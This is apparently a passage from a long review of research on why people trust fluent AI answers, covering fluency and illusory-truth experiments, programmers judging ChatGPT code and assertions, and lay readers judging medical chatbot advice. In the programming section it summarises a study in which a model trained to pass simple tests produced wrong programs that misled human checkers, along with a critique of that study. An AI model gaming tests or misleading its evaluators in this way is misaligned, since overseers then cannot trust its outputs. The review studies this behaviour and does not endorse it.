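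Another explanation is that people learn to associate ease with truth. A fact has many wrong versions and only one right version, so people tend to meet the right one more often, and it becomes easier to process. Christian Unkelbach (2007) showed that people can learn the opposite association. He asked participants to judge obviously true and obviously false statements and told them whether each judgment was correct. The true statements were always in hard-to-read colours and the false ones in easy-to-read colours. Afterwards, when participants judged statements whose truth they did not know, they accepted the hard-to-read ones more often.

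On this account, readers' trust in fluent AI text depends on their past experience. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished writing used to take education and editing, so it was an imperfect sign of competence. Readers who learned that association from human writers would at first apply it to AI answers too. They would lose it only if they regularly found out that fluent answers were wrong, and people who cannot check an answer may never find out.

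*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* reports two experiments that extended Unkelbach's method. Participants found it harder to learn that repetition was a sign of falseness than to learn the same about colour contrast. After learning it about contrast, they did not apply it to repeated statements. A user who has become wary of smooth prose may therefore still find a familiar claim convincing.

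Other explanations involve memory. Readers may mistake ease of reading for familiarity, so a clear sentence feels like something they have heard before and therefore probably true. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010), in *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling*, report that retrieving a statement from memory can itself make it seem truer. In the referential theory, a statement seems true when a person's memory already contains the things it mentions and links them consistently. Repetition strengthens those links, but only if the repeated versions mean the same thing.

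Referential theory gives fluent wording a smaller role. An assistant's claim that water boils at 85 °C on the summit of Mount Everest would seem true mainly because the reader already connects mountains with lower boiling points, and fluent wording would add little. Hearing the claim again in different words should make it seem truer, but hearing it with a different temperature should not.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis cannot show which explanation is right, because the studies were not designed to vary what the theories disagree about. The effect of repetition seems to persist when the wording changes, which suggests that ease in recognising the letters is not what matters most. But repeated meaning is also easier to understand, so the finding fits an explanation based on ease as well as one based on memory. Colour contrast did not change judgments, which counts against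 the idea that ease from any source feels like truth. Unkelbach's reversal is hard to explain without learning. The explanations are compatible, and more than one may be right.

### From easy reading to trust in AI answers

People who say that AI answers are convincing because they are fluent rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Ease of reading raises judged truth.
2. AI text is easier to read than what people would otherwise read.
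3. An effect found on single sentences carries over to long answers.
4. Readers do not discount ease whose source they know.

The colour experiment by Reber and Schwarz supports the claim that ease of processing raises judged truth. So does a study listed in *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, in which people judged rhymed sayings more accurate than unrhymed ones. The best objection is that Aktepe and Heck made reading easier without changing judgments of truth. One reply is that AI writing makes the meaning easier to grasp, whereas contrast only makes the letters easier to see. But experiments on wording have also had disappointing results. In an experiment published in 2010, readers judged concretely worded trivia truer than abstractly worded trivia. A preregistered replication by Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019) found a much smaller effect that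 might have been zero.

Fluency may affect judgments of truth only when people lack relevant knowledge. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports two new experiments, with 324 participants, that favour a model in which people consult their knowledge first, rather than an earlier theory that they rely on fluency even when they know better. Fluent wording could still make AI answers seem more accurate, since people who ask an assistant a question often lack the knowledge to check the reply. Experts should be less affected in their own field.

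In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) directly compared how easy AI and human texts are to read. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts of many kinds and asked it to continue each one in the same style. They then cut its continuation and the original author's to about 100 words. Each of 254 native Czech speakers read 17 pairs and said which text was easier to read and which a person had written. Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs.

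The difference is clear, and it might be larger for English-speaking readers, since models learn from far more English than Czech. But the task was to imitate passages, and the researchers told the model that its text need not be factually correct. The source collection includes transcribed speech and internet writing, which can be awkward to read, so the comparison may have favored the model. Someone who asks an assistant about a medicine would otherwise probably read a professionally edited health website, and the assistant's advantage there could be much smaller. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

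A more basic objection is that fluency may raise judged accuracy mainly when it stands out, as Hansen and colleagues proposed. People who read one assistant's answers all day find all of them easy to read, so fluency might stop influencing them. In that case, it could still make an assistant more believable than a clumsily written human source, but it would not make one AI answer more believable than another.

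There is less evidence that these findings extend from sentences to long answers. Oppenheimer used passages longer than a sentence, but his readers judged the writers rather than the accuracy of the text. The closest experiments on factual material used video. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed 333 Americans a two-minute lesson on viruses, either clear or with a ghostly second image over the picture. The distortion lowered ratings of how easy the video was to process from 86.7 to 57.2 on a 100-point scale, and of its credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a 7-point scale.

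When the researchers used a seven-and-a-half-minute lesson with a fainter ghost image, its credibility did not differ significantly from that of the clear version. In their final experiment, a synthetic face and voice reduced credibility from 6.18 to 5.64, but viewers found the video just as easy to process, so ease of processing cannot explain the drop. Suspicion may explain it better, because in all three experiments viewers who thought someone had digitally altered the video also found it less credible.

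Fluent wording may make an answer seem more accurate by giving readers less reason to doubt it. Readers who find misspellings and muddled sentences may reasonably suspect that the writer was careless with the facts too. If this is how fluency helps, polishing an answer should stop raising its judged accuracy once nothing in the text looks wrong. Experiments that compare doctors' answers with AI answers use texts of a realistic length, but they cannot settle the matter because the answers differ in content as well as ease of reading.

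The claim that readers do not discount ease of reading is the hardest to defend as it stands, because people can ignore how easy or hard a text feels to read when the cause is obvious and irrelevant. In another of Oppenheimer's experiments, a passage was hard to read because the printer was visibly low on toner, and readers did not judge the author more harshly for it. Someone who knows that AI assistants always write smoothly could discount smoothness in the same way.

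Readers can see that faint toner has nothing to do with the author, but clear wording seems to be part of the thought itself. Many readers also seem not to know where the ease comes from. Participants in a study by Milička and colleagues tended to think that the text they found easier was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of identifying the human text were nearly eight times higher when they found it the easier of the two. With feedback after each pair, the odds were about 3.4 times higher. People who attribute the ease to a human author have no reason to discount it as a feature of machine writing.

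Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in the illusory truth effect between studies that warned people that some statements might be false and studies that did not. Those warnings did not tell people why a statement felt familiar, so it is still unknown whether people would discount the fluency of an AI answer after learning exactly how it arises. Together, the four premises make a small effect of fluency plausible when the alternative to an AI answer is clumsy writing, but they do not make it likely that fluency alone explains much of the trust in AI answers.

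### A polished answer that someone reads once

A user who asks a single question and acts on a well-written wrong answer may never have seen the claim before. In that case, the illusory truth effect, at least in its usual form, cannot be responsible, and any effect of the polished writing must come from ease of reading. Estimates of that effect range from zero to about half a standard deviation, and the larger ones are in doubt. If the true effect is near the 0.13 standard deviations found in the original colour experiment, then out of 100 readers who would each have been undecided about a claim, easier reading would lead about five more to accept it. Assertive wording, detail and the plausibility of the claim itself probably have a larger effect.

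In Zhang's provenance study, 81 readers who saw no signal of reliability failed to tell fluent fabrications from true summaries. This does not show that the fluent wording caused the failure, because the readers might have done no better with clumsy text. A clean test would present the same right and wrong answers in fluent and awkward versions, matched for claims, length and degree of certainty. If the fluent versions raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, fluency would be producing the bias. Adding a version that is awkward but free of language errors would help separate the effort of reading from the suspicion that errors arouse.

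Repetition can also occur within a single answer, since assistants often state a conclusion at the start, explain it, and state it again at the end. The illusory truth effect appears in studies with no delay between the two encounters (0.46), so the restatement could make the conclusion seem truer. But readers can tell that the closing sentence repeats the opening one, and the studies used lists of unrelated statements, not arguments, so this possibility needs its own experiment.

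### The same false claim from several assistants

Suppose a user planning a trip reads in passing, in an AI assistant's answer, that water boils at 85 °C on the summit of Everest. A week later, a second assistant gives the same figure in an answer about cooking at altitude, and a third gives it in one about air pressure. The user may well become more confident each time, and part of that increase would be reasonable, because agreement between sources is evidence.

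When two AI assistants give the same answer, the strength of that evidence depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or about 94%. If they always make the same errors, their agreement adds no evidence, and the chance that they are right stays at 80%. Real assistants fall between these extremes, since companies train them on much of the same text. A user who treats them as independent will be overconfident even without any illusory truth effect.

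Repetition could raise judged accuracy further, and the different wording would probably not prevent this, given the results for reworded statements. What the user was doing when they first saw the claim seems to matter more. People who judge whether a statement is true when they first see it are much less affected by repetition than people who only read it. A user who asked the first assistant for the boiling point and thought about whether the answer was right would therefore be better protected than one who noticed it in an answer about something else. Ye and colleagues say this protection appears to fade after about two days. Repetition seems most likely to raise the judged accuracy of claims that appear as background detail in answers to other questions.

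The size of the effect after three or more encounters is less clear. Ye and colleagues left out studies in which participants saw a statement several times before the final judgment. In Hasher and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the repeated statements kept rising over three sessions, but the students had to rate every statement each time, which few users of an assistant do.

If the second assistant disagrees and gives 70 °C, the rise in judged truth should stop, because referential theory implies that conflicting figures will not strengthen each other. If it adds that 85 °C is a common error, the false claim may even seem less true than a new one, as happened on average in studies that marked statements as false from the start. Qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that" had this effect in the few studies that used them, but simple labels did not. However, models tend to remove such qualifiers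 when they rewrite text, so readers of the next answer may not see a doubt that one source expressed.

An experiment could separate the two causes of rising confidence by showing readers the same false claim in three answers and telling half of them that all three came from the same model. Those told this would have no good reason to count the second and third answers as new evidence. If they still trusted the claim more than people who had read it once, the increase would be an illusory truth effect.

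## Preferring an answer and missing its errors: programming questions

Programming questions make it easier to study answers of realistic length, because experts can usually establish whether an answer is right and readers can often test it by running the code. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The participants mostly preferred the human answers, although the study has a reputation for showing that programmers prefer ChatGPT because it writes so well, even when it is wrong. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025), for instance, cites it for the claim that many developers prefer ChatGPT. The study is still useful because the researchers separately measured which answer programmers preferred, how correct they thought each one was, and how often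 they missed an error.

### The answers and the people who judged them

Kabir and colleagues chose 517 questions, balanced by popularity, age and type, and gave each one to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two of the authors checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, documentation and tutorials. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers, counting any answer with even one faulty line of code or misused term, so some of these answers may still have been useful. The authors did not check the human answers in the same way, so the study gives no human error rate for comparison.

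They also labelled 77% of ChatGPT's answers as verbose, meaning that the answers contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material. ChatGPT's answers were about 25% longer than the human ones, averaging 266 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 214.

The researchers also ran word-counting software on the answers to another 2,000 questions. ChatGPT's answers contained 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", but no more words of certainty, such as "always". They scored 13% higher on a measure of confident, influential language. Their confident tone seems to have come mostly from leaving out words of doubt. Wu and colleagues found this kind of plain wording at least as persuasive as wording with "undoubtedly".

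Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then judged answers to eight of the questions. For each question they saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer, in random order and with identical formatting. They rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5, chose the one they preferred and guessed which came from ChatGPT. They could search the web and run the code, but could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, which produced 56 pairs of ratings.

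| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference | Human answer 65% of the time, ChatGPT's 35% |
| Judged accuracy, from 1 to 5 | Human answers 4.41, ChatGPT's 3.21 |
| Missed errors | Participants failed to recognise a wrong ChatGPT answer 39% of the time |

The participants thus preferred the human answers and also thought them more correct, but they could still have missed errors in the ChatGPT answers. A programmer who gives a wrong ChatGPT answer 4 out of 5 and the human answer 5 has missed the error, while still preferring the human answer and thinking it more accurate. Someone can also spot a mistake in an answer but prefer it because the explanation is clearer. The participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have influenced all their ratings.

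In signal detection terms, the 39% is F, the share of wrong answers that readers accept. Kabir and colleagues do not report H, the share of ChatGPT's right answers that the participants accepted. The programmers could tell right from wrong fairly well if H was around 90%, but hardly at all if it was around 45%. The 39% also has no comparison with wrong answers written by people, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT's style raised judged accuracy.

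### Did programmers like the wrong answers?

In the study, 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong, but much of that figure reflects the questions used. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, which the researchers had picked at random from the 517, so a person who chose among its answers without regard for correctness would choose a wrong one about 62.5% of the time.

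The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in about 20 of the 56 pairs, and roughly 15 of those 20 answers were wrong. If the participants had been indifferent to correctness, 12 or 13 would have been wrong. A difference of two or three choices, made by twelve people about eight questions, is very weak evidence of a preference for wrong answers. The estimate of 12 or 13 also assumes that 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they judged were wrong, which may not be exact because not every participant finished all eight questions.

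The 77% figure still suggests that participants did not reliably notice errors. If they had, they would have chosen ChatGPT mainly when it was right, and the share of wrong answers among those choices would have been far below 62.5%, the share in the whole set. However, the set had only three right ChatGPT answers, so the result could depend on one or two questions where the human answer was unusually good.

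### The participants' own explanations

Kabir and colleagues interviewed the participants after the ratings and asked those who had missed an error why. Seven of the twelve mentioned ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and its comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions. The researchers conclude that polite, articulate, textbook-like answers made participants less wary.

This is plausible, but interviews are a poor way to establish it. Participants were explaining a mistake after learning that they had made it, and people can easily give a sensible reason without knowing the real one. Six blamed their lack of expertise, yet the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with the topic and missing errors, though with so few participants they could have missed a real one. Participants' reasons also mix style with content, since a clumsily written answer can still be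 comprehensive.

Six of the twelve participants said language style affected which answer they preferred, but two of those six liked the casual human style better. Ten of the twelve named correctness as the main reason for their preferences.

Most importantly, the study did not vary style on its own. ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in length, tone, structure and content at once, so the study cannot separate the effect of processing fluency from that of, for example, the number of reasons an answer offers.

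### Later experiments with code and explanations

*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) varied a surface feature of AI-generated code: whether it had comments, which are plain-language notes that do not affect what the code does. The study's 173 programmers first tried to solve a JavaScript problem alone, then received an AI-generated solution with or without comments. Programmers adopted more of the code when it had comments, whatever their expertise, as measured by how closely their final programs resembled the AI's. But adopting code is closer to preferring it than to judging it correct, and comments can help people understand a solution well enough to use it properly, so the experiment does not show that comments hide errors.

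Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) came closer to addressing that question in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result lacks some required property. They asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge ten assertions each. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the assertions, and about half were wrong.

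The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. By the formulas given earlier, these rates give a d' of about 0.62 and a c of about −0.33, so the programmers had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones but leaned clearly towards accepting. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Those who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97.

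One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. The wrong assertion looks sensible but rejects a correct result whenever a shared element appears twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the fault, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it. Testing the wrong assertion once on the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] would have exposed the mistake.

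Kaufman and colleagues suggest two reasons for this tendency. Programmers may be too ready to accept AI suggestions, or it may be harder to find a fault in a logical statement than to confirm it is sound. The experiment included no human-written assertions, so its results can't be used to separate the two explanations.

It also tested explanations by giving some assertions a comment that described them exactly, some a comment with mistakes, and others no comment. The comments did not improve accuracy overall. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference was not statistically significant, but the difference between incomplete and exact comments was. Programmers were also more confident with the incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99). Because the incomplete comment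 was misleading as well as vague, the result concerns content as much as style.

Clear presentation can help people who cannot read code find flaws in AI answers. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in a model's plain-language account of its data analyses. The researchers warned participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the best performers. Participants still missed serious flaws, including some that took no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, the model had to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed. When the researchers divided the text into clearly separated steps, eight of nine noticed, but when they also listed alternative methods, only four of nine did. Separating the steps made little difference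 for most other flaws.

These groups are tiny, but the result helps balance the interviews, because good organisation made an error easier to see. It also shows that general suspicion is not enough, since a reader can believe that an assistant is often wrong without knowing which answer is wrong. Programming students already have some of this suspicion. In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), 24 of 61 said they distrusted the functionality of AI-generated code, 24 said they trusted it, and none trusted it highly.

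### Running the code

Programmers can test an AI's answer by running the code instead of judging it by how it reads. If the code crashes, they know immediately that something is wrong, however confident the wording. People who ask about history or medicine rarely get such immediate feedback.

Running an answer's code does not expose every error. All twelve participants in the study by Kabir and colleagues ran code from at least one answer, and they still missed errors. The researchers observed that this often happened when checking meant running the code in a programming environment or reading long documentation. A program can also run without fault and solve the wrong problem. In the study's 517 answers, misunderstandings of the question were more common than faulty code.

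Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed how wrong programs can pass people's tests. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult problem, and could write and run test cases. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs from a model trained to imitate correct solutions. The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, which resembled the tests people tend to write. The students accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs from this version, some of which passed every test a student had written.

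The new programs were also less readable, with more complicated structure and fewer separate functions, so fluency cannot explain why students missed these errors. The poor readability may even have made the errors harder to notice, because students who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests.

There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, reports that the experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases. The code also limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The post did not repeat the human part of the programming study. This criticism weakens the claim about training, but the students did accept nearly half of a set of wrong programs that they were free to test.

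### Better models and fewer checks

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the 52% error rate is a poor guide to today's assistants. In a small check by Kabir and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered 6 of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Models now find errors that people miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a reviewing agent built on Claude Opus 5 found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before new code entered a project, and 64% of the bugs that were discovered only afterwards. Agents also write much of the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' accepted contributions were less often the source of a later bug than human ones, although the difference was mostly not significant.

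Preferences may have changed as well. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, gave 363 Stack Overflow questions about hardware design to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Nineteen engineers found the AI answer more readable than the accepted human one in 58% of cases and less readable in 35%, though they marked 69% of the AI answers as verbose. The engineers judged readability rather than overall quality, so this finding doesn't reverse the earlier result. They also knew which answer came from a model, and the study did not measure whether the answers were correct.

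AI answers to programming questions contain fewer errors than they did in 2023, so accepting one is safer, but the remaining errors may well be those that a quick run of the code doesn't reveal.

People may also stop looking for errors. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 59% of the AI-written contributions with any recorded review were reviewed only by other AI agents, though project maintainers may have read some without commenting. Software engineering students in the focus groups of *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) knew that AI might be wrong and sometimes used its output anyway. One said that when AI produces a whole design, "you don't actually see the issues". That student missed the errors without judging the design correct, so an accuracy rating would not have revealed the problem.

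## Trusting right and wrong medical answers alike

Most people cannot test a medical answer the way a programmer can test code, but many ask chatbots medical questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

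*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how well lay readers tell good medical answers from bad ones. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Both titles overstate the results. Participants were poor at telling the answers apart, but the experiments do not show that they trusted good and bad answers equally, or that the writing was the reason.

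### What "low accuracy" meant

The researchers took 150 questions, spread evenly over six areas such as symptoms, surgery and medication, from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians reply to patients. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians then marked the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer as "yes" if everything in it was accurate and up to date, "no" if it included inaccurate information, and "maybe" if its information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation.

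An answer counted as high accuracy if at least two physicians said yes and none said no, and as low accuracy if most of them said maybe or no. By this rule, 56% of the answers were high accuracy and 44% were low. An answer with one yes and three maybes falls in the low group even though no physician found a mistake in it, so a reader who accepts a low-accuracy answer has not necessarily made an error. The rule is also slightly unclear, because the researchers' point system would put an answer with three yeses and one no in the high group, while their written definition would exclude it.

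The four physicians knew that an AI had written the answers, and this seems to have lowered their marks. The researchers asked three of them to grade the HealthTap doctors' replies as well. Six other physicians graded a mixture of GPT-3's answers and doctors' replies without knowing who had written what. Three physicians' marks add up to a score between 3 and 9:

| Graders | GPT-3's answers | Doctors' replies |
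|---|---|---|
| Knew the source | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Did not know the source | 8.1 | 8.2 |

Different people graded the two rows, but a difference in strictness cannot explain the gap, because both groups scored the doctors' replies almost the same. The physicians who knew the source may have been prejudiced against AI, or they may have read its answers more carefully and found real faults. Either way, graders who did not know the source would probably have put fewer than 44% of the answers in the low-accuracy group. Some lay readers who accepted a "low-accuracy" answer may therefore have agreed with physicians who judged the text alone.

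### What the lay participants concluded

The researchers recruited about 100 adults online for each of three experiments. Each participant read ten questions, each with one answer drawn at random from a pool of 30 doctors' replies, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy GPT-3 answers.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about 50% of the time for doctors' replies, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, which is no better than chance. Their confidence averaged between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 whether or not they had guessed correctly.

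Chatbots have since become easier to recognise. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians with ChatGPT on questions about drug treatment, and evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised ChatGPT's answers in at least 98.6% of cases. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' answers. GPT-3's answers had been about as short as those of the HealthTap doctors.

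Participants in the second experiment were not told where the answers came from. They said whether each answer was valid, then rated it from 1 to 5 on several other questions, imagining they were the patient.

| Average judgment | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
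| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would search for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' replies on validity, trust and completeness. Low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly on these measures from either the doctors' replies or the high-accuracy AI answers.

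Participants trusted low-accuracy answers 0.20 points less than high-accuracy ones. This difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced it, but that does not show that people trust both kinds equally. The data are compatible with no gap or with one about twice as large. High-accuracy answers also averaged higher on validity, completeness and willingness to follow the advice. Participants probably noticed the difference in accuracy a little. Warren and colleagues, whose questions included a drug dose, likewise found that right answers scored only slightly higher than wrong ones.

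If the low-accuracy answers are treated as wrong, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 87% of the wrong ones. That gives a d' (discrimination) of about 0.5 and a c (acceptance bias) of about −1.4. The programmers who judged assertions for Kaufman and colleagues had a similar d', 0.62, but a c of only −0.33. The medical readers were about as good at telling right from wrong but much more inclined to accept answers. This may be partly because the question used "valid", a looser word than "correct", and partly because many of the answers were only debatable.

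GPT-3 answered each question once, so its high- and low-accuracy answers were to different questions. If GPT-3 did better on easy questions, readers may have been reacting partly to the topic. Showing different readers a right and a wrong answer to the same question would have avoided this problem.

The paper also warns that participants were inclined to follow potentially harmful advice. Their average willingness to follow low-accuracy advice was fairly high, at 3.85, but the physicians had graded the answers for accuracy, not harm. None of the participants had the condition in question, and people who do may act more carefully.

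### Whether easier reading explains the ratings

The doctors' replies are a weak standard of comparison. They averaged 47 words, and some were rough. One, about taping an athlete's fingers, had little punctuation and several misspellings. Much of another, to a patient with headaches after a brain injury, repeated the question. The physicians who graded such replies thought them accurate, but outscoring them does not show that GPT-3 would outscore what a doctor would say in a consultation or the text of an edited health website.

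Shekar and colleagues used software to compare the writing and found no significant differences in length, sentiment or reading ease. They conclude that they had controlled for any language differences that could have affected the ratings. That conclusion is too strong, because the reading-ease formula uses only sentence length and syllables per word, so it is unaffected by a misspelling, a missing comma or a muddled order of points.

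Participants said they understood the AI answers better than the doctors' replies, by about a quarter of a point in the first experiment and about half a point in the second. By this measure, processing fluency was higher for the AI answers, which may have contributed to their better scores. Respondents to the survey in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) also said that AI's objective tone and the way it presents information made them trust it more.

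Ease of reading explains less well why participants were so poor at telling good AI answers from bad ones. They found both kinds about equally easy to understand, so ease didn't help them tell the difference. As with the readers in Zhang's study, though, they might have done no better with clumsy text.

Assertiveness probably doesn't explain why the AI answers did better than the doctors' answers. The physicians who did not know the source also scored how definitive each answer was, and gave GPT-3 an average of 7.6 and the doctors 7.7. Some of GPT-3's answers were plainly hedged. When a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described the drain that treats it.

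The HealthTap study is good evidence that lay readers are poor at distinguishing between medical answers, but it provides very little evidence about why. The answers differed in both style and content, as in the comparison of ChatGPT with Stack Overflow, so the study cannot identify what raised the ratings.

### Trust in a doctor's name

In the third experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, whatever the true source. High-accuracy AI answers earned an average trust of 4.55 under the doctor label and 4.10 under each of the other two. For low-accuracy AI answers, the three averages were 4.09, 3.93 and 4.01, which did not differ significantly. The doctors' own replies scored 4.15 under the doctor label and 3.75 under the AI-assisted label.

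Participants judged 95% to 96% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid under all three labels. So the doctor label seems to have changed how much people trusted an answer but not whether they thought it was valid, although the share judged valid had little room to rise.

Shekar and colleagues suggest that attributing an answer to a doctor and high accuracy reinforce each other, since the doctor label raised trust only in the better AI answers. The evidence for this is weak. Only about 33 people saw each label, and the difference between a gain of 0.45 for good answers and 0.16 for poor ones could easily be due to chance. The researchers also ran 24 tests of the label, covering eight questions for each of three kinds of answer, and two were significant. Neither would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

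### How accurate newer models are

GPT-3 is several generations out of date, and newer models do much better on exam questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), GPT-5 answered 92% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89% and Claude Opus 4.1 86%, and all three models already have successors. Open questions from the public are harder to grade. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from five public chatbots were "highly problematic". To look for failures, researchers gave consumer assistants, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 32 difficult cases from real patients (*ClinEdge*, 2026). Because the cases were difficult, the results cannot show how often these assistants err on everyday questions.

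Estimates of accuracy also depend on the form of the test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health assistant on 60 written cases and compared its advice with physicians' on a four-step scale, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department. According to *CARE-Bench*, the assistant recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

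*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) ran the same 60 cases through six leading models in four formats and found no stable failure rate across models. On one asthma case, three models chose the right level of care between 0% and 24% of the time when they had to pick from fixed options, but 100% of the time when they could write freely. The free-text result is probably closer to what people experience with a chatbot, since they read prose rather than a letter from A to D, but they still have to work out what the prose means for them.

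### Acting on a chatbot's advice

Better answers do not help much if people cannot recognize them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked them to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

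Working alone from the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and most people in every group chose the wrong one.

Many errors arose before participants judged the models' suggestions, because participants often left out important symptoms and the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Participants then chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. On average, a model suggested about 2.2 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants ended with a list of 1.3 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct.

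Participants were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but they were not simply credulous, since they discarded many good suggestions along with the bad. A few judged the model by its manner, and one explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, so the models are old. A newer assistant that asks for missing symptoms might close part of the gap, but it would not necessarily make users better at choosing between its suggestions.

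People can also be too reluctant to accept advice. In the randomised trial in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants chose a level of care, consulted either the symptom app Ada or ChatGPT, and chose again. Those who had been wrong and then received correct advice from Ada switched to the right answer in only 37% of cases. Those who had been right and received wrong advice kept their answer in 72% of cases. Accuracy still rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada, because its advice was usually right. With ChatGPT it barely changed (54.8% to 54.2%), and users got worse at recognising cases that needed no doctor, from 16.3% correct to 8.1%.

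*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), a survey of 297 crowd workers, suggests similar caution outside the laboratory. About half of the 63 respondents who had used chatbots for health information followed the advice, and about a fifth checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Checking less often is less dangerous if people also act on the advice less often, but 63 users are too few to show whether those who acted on it were the ones who had checked it.

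### Obvious errors and friendly chatbots

Lay readers distinguish accurate from inaccurate answers much better when the errors are blatant. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about five common problems, such as heartburn, a rash or a child's fever. Between 62% and 87% of participants agreed that each accurate reply was accurate, and between 11% and 36% agreed that each inaccurate one was. The pooled rates are about 75% and 23%, which gives a d' of about 1.4 with almost no bias toward accepting replies. Participants trusted the inaccurate replies about two points less than the accurate ones on a seven-point scale.

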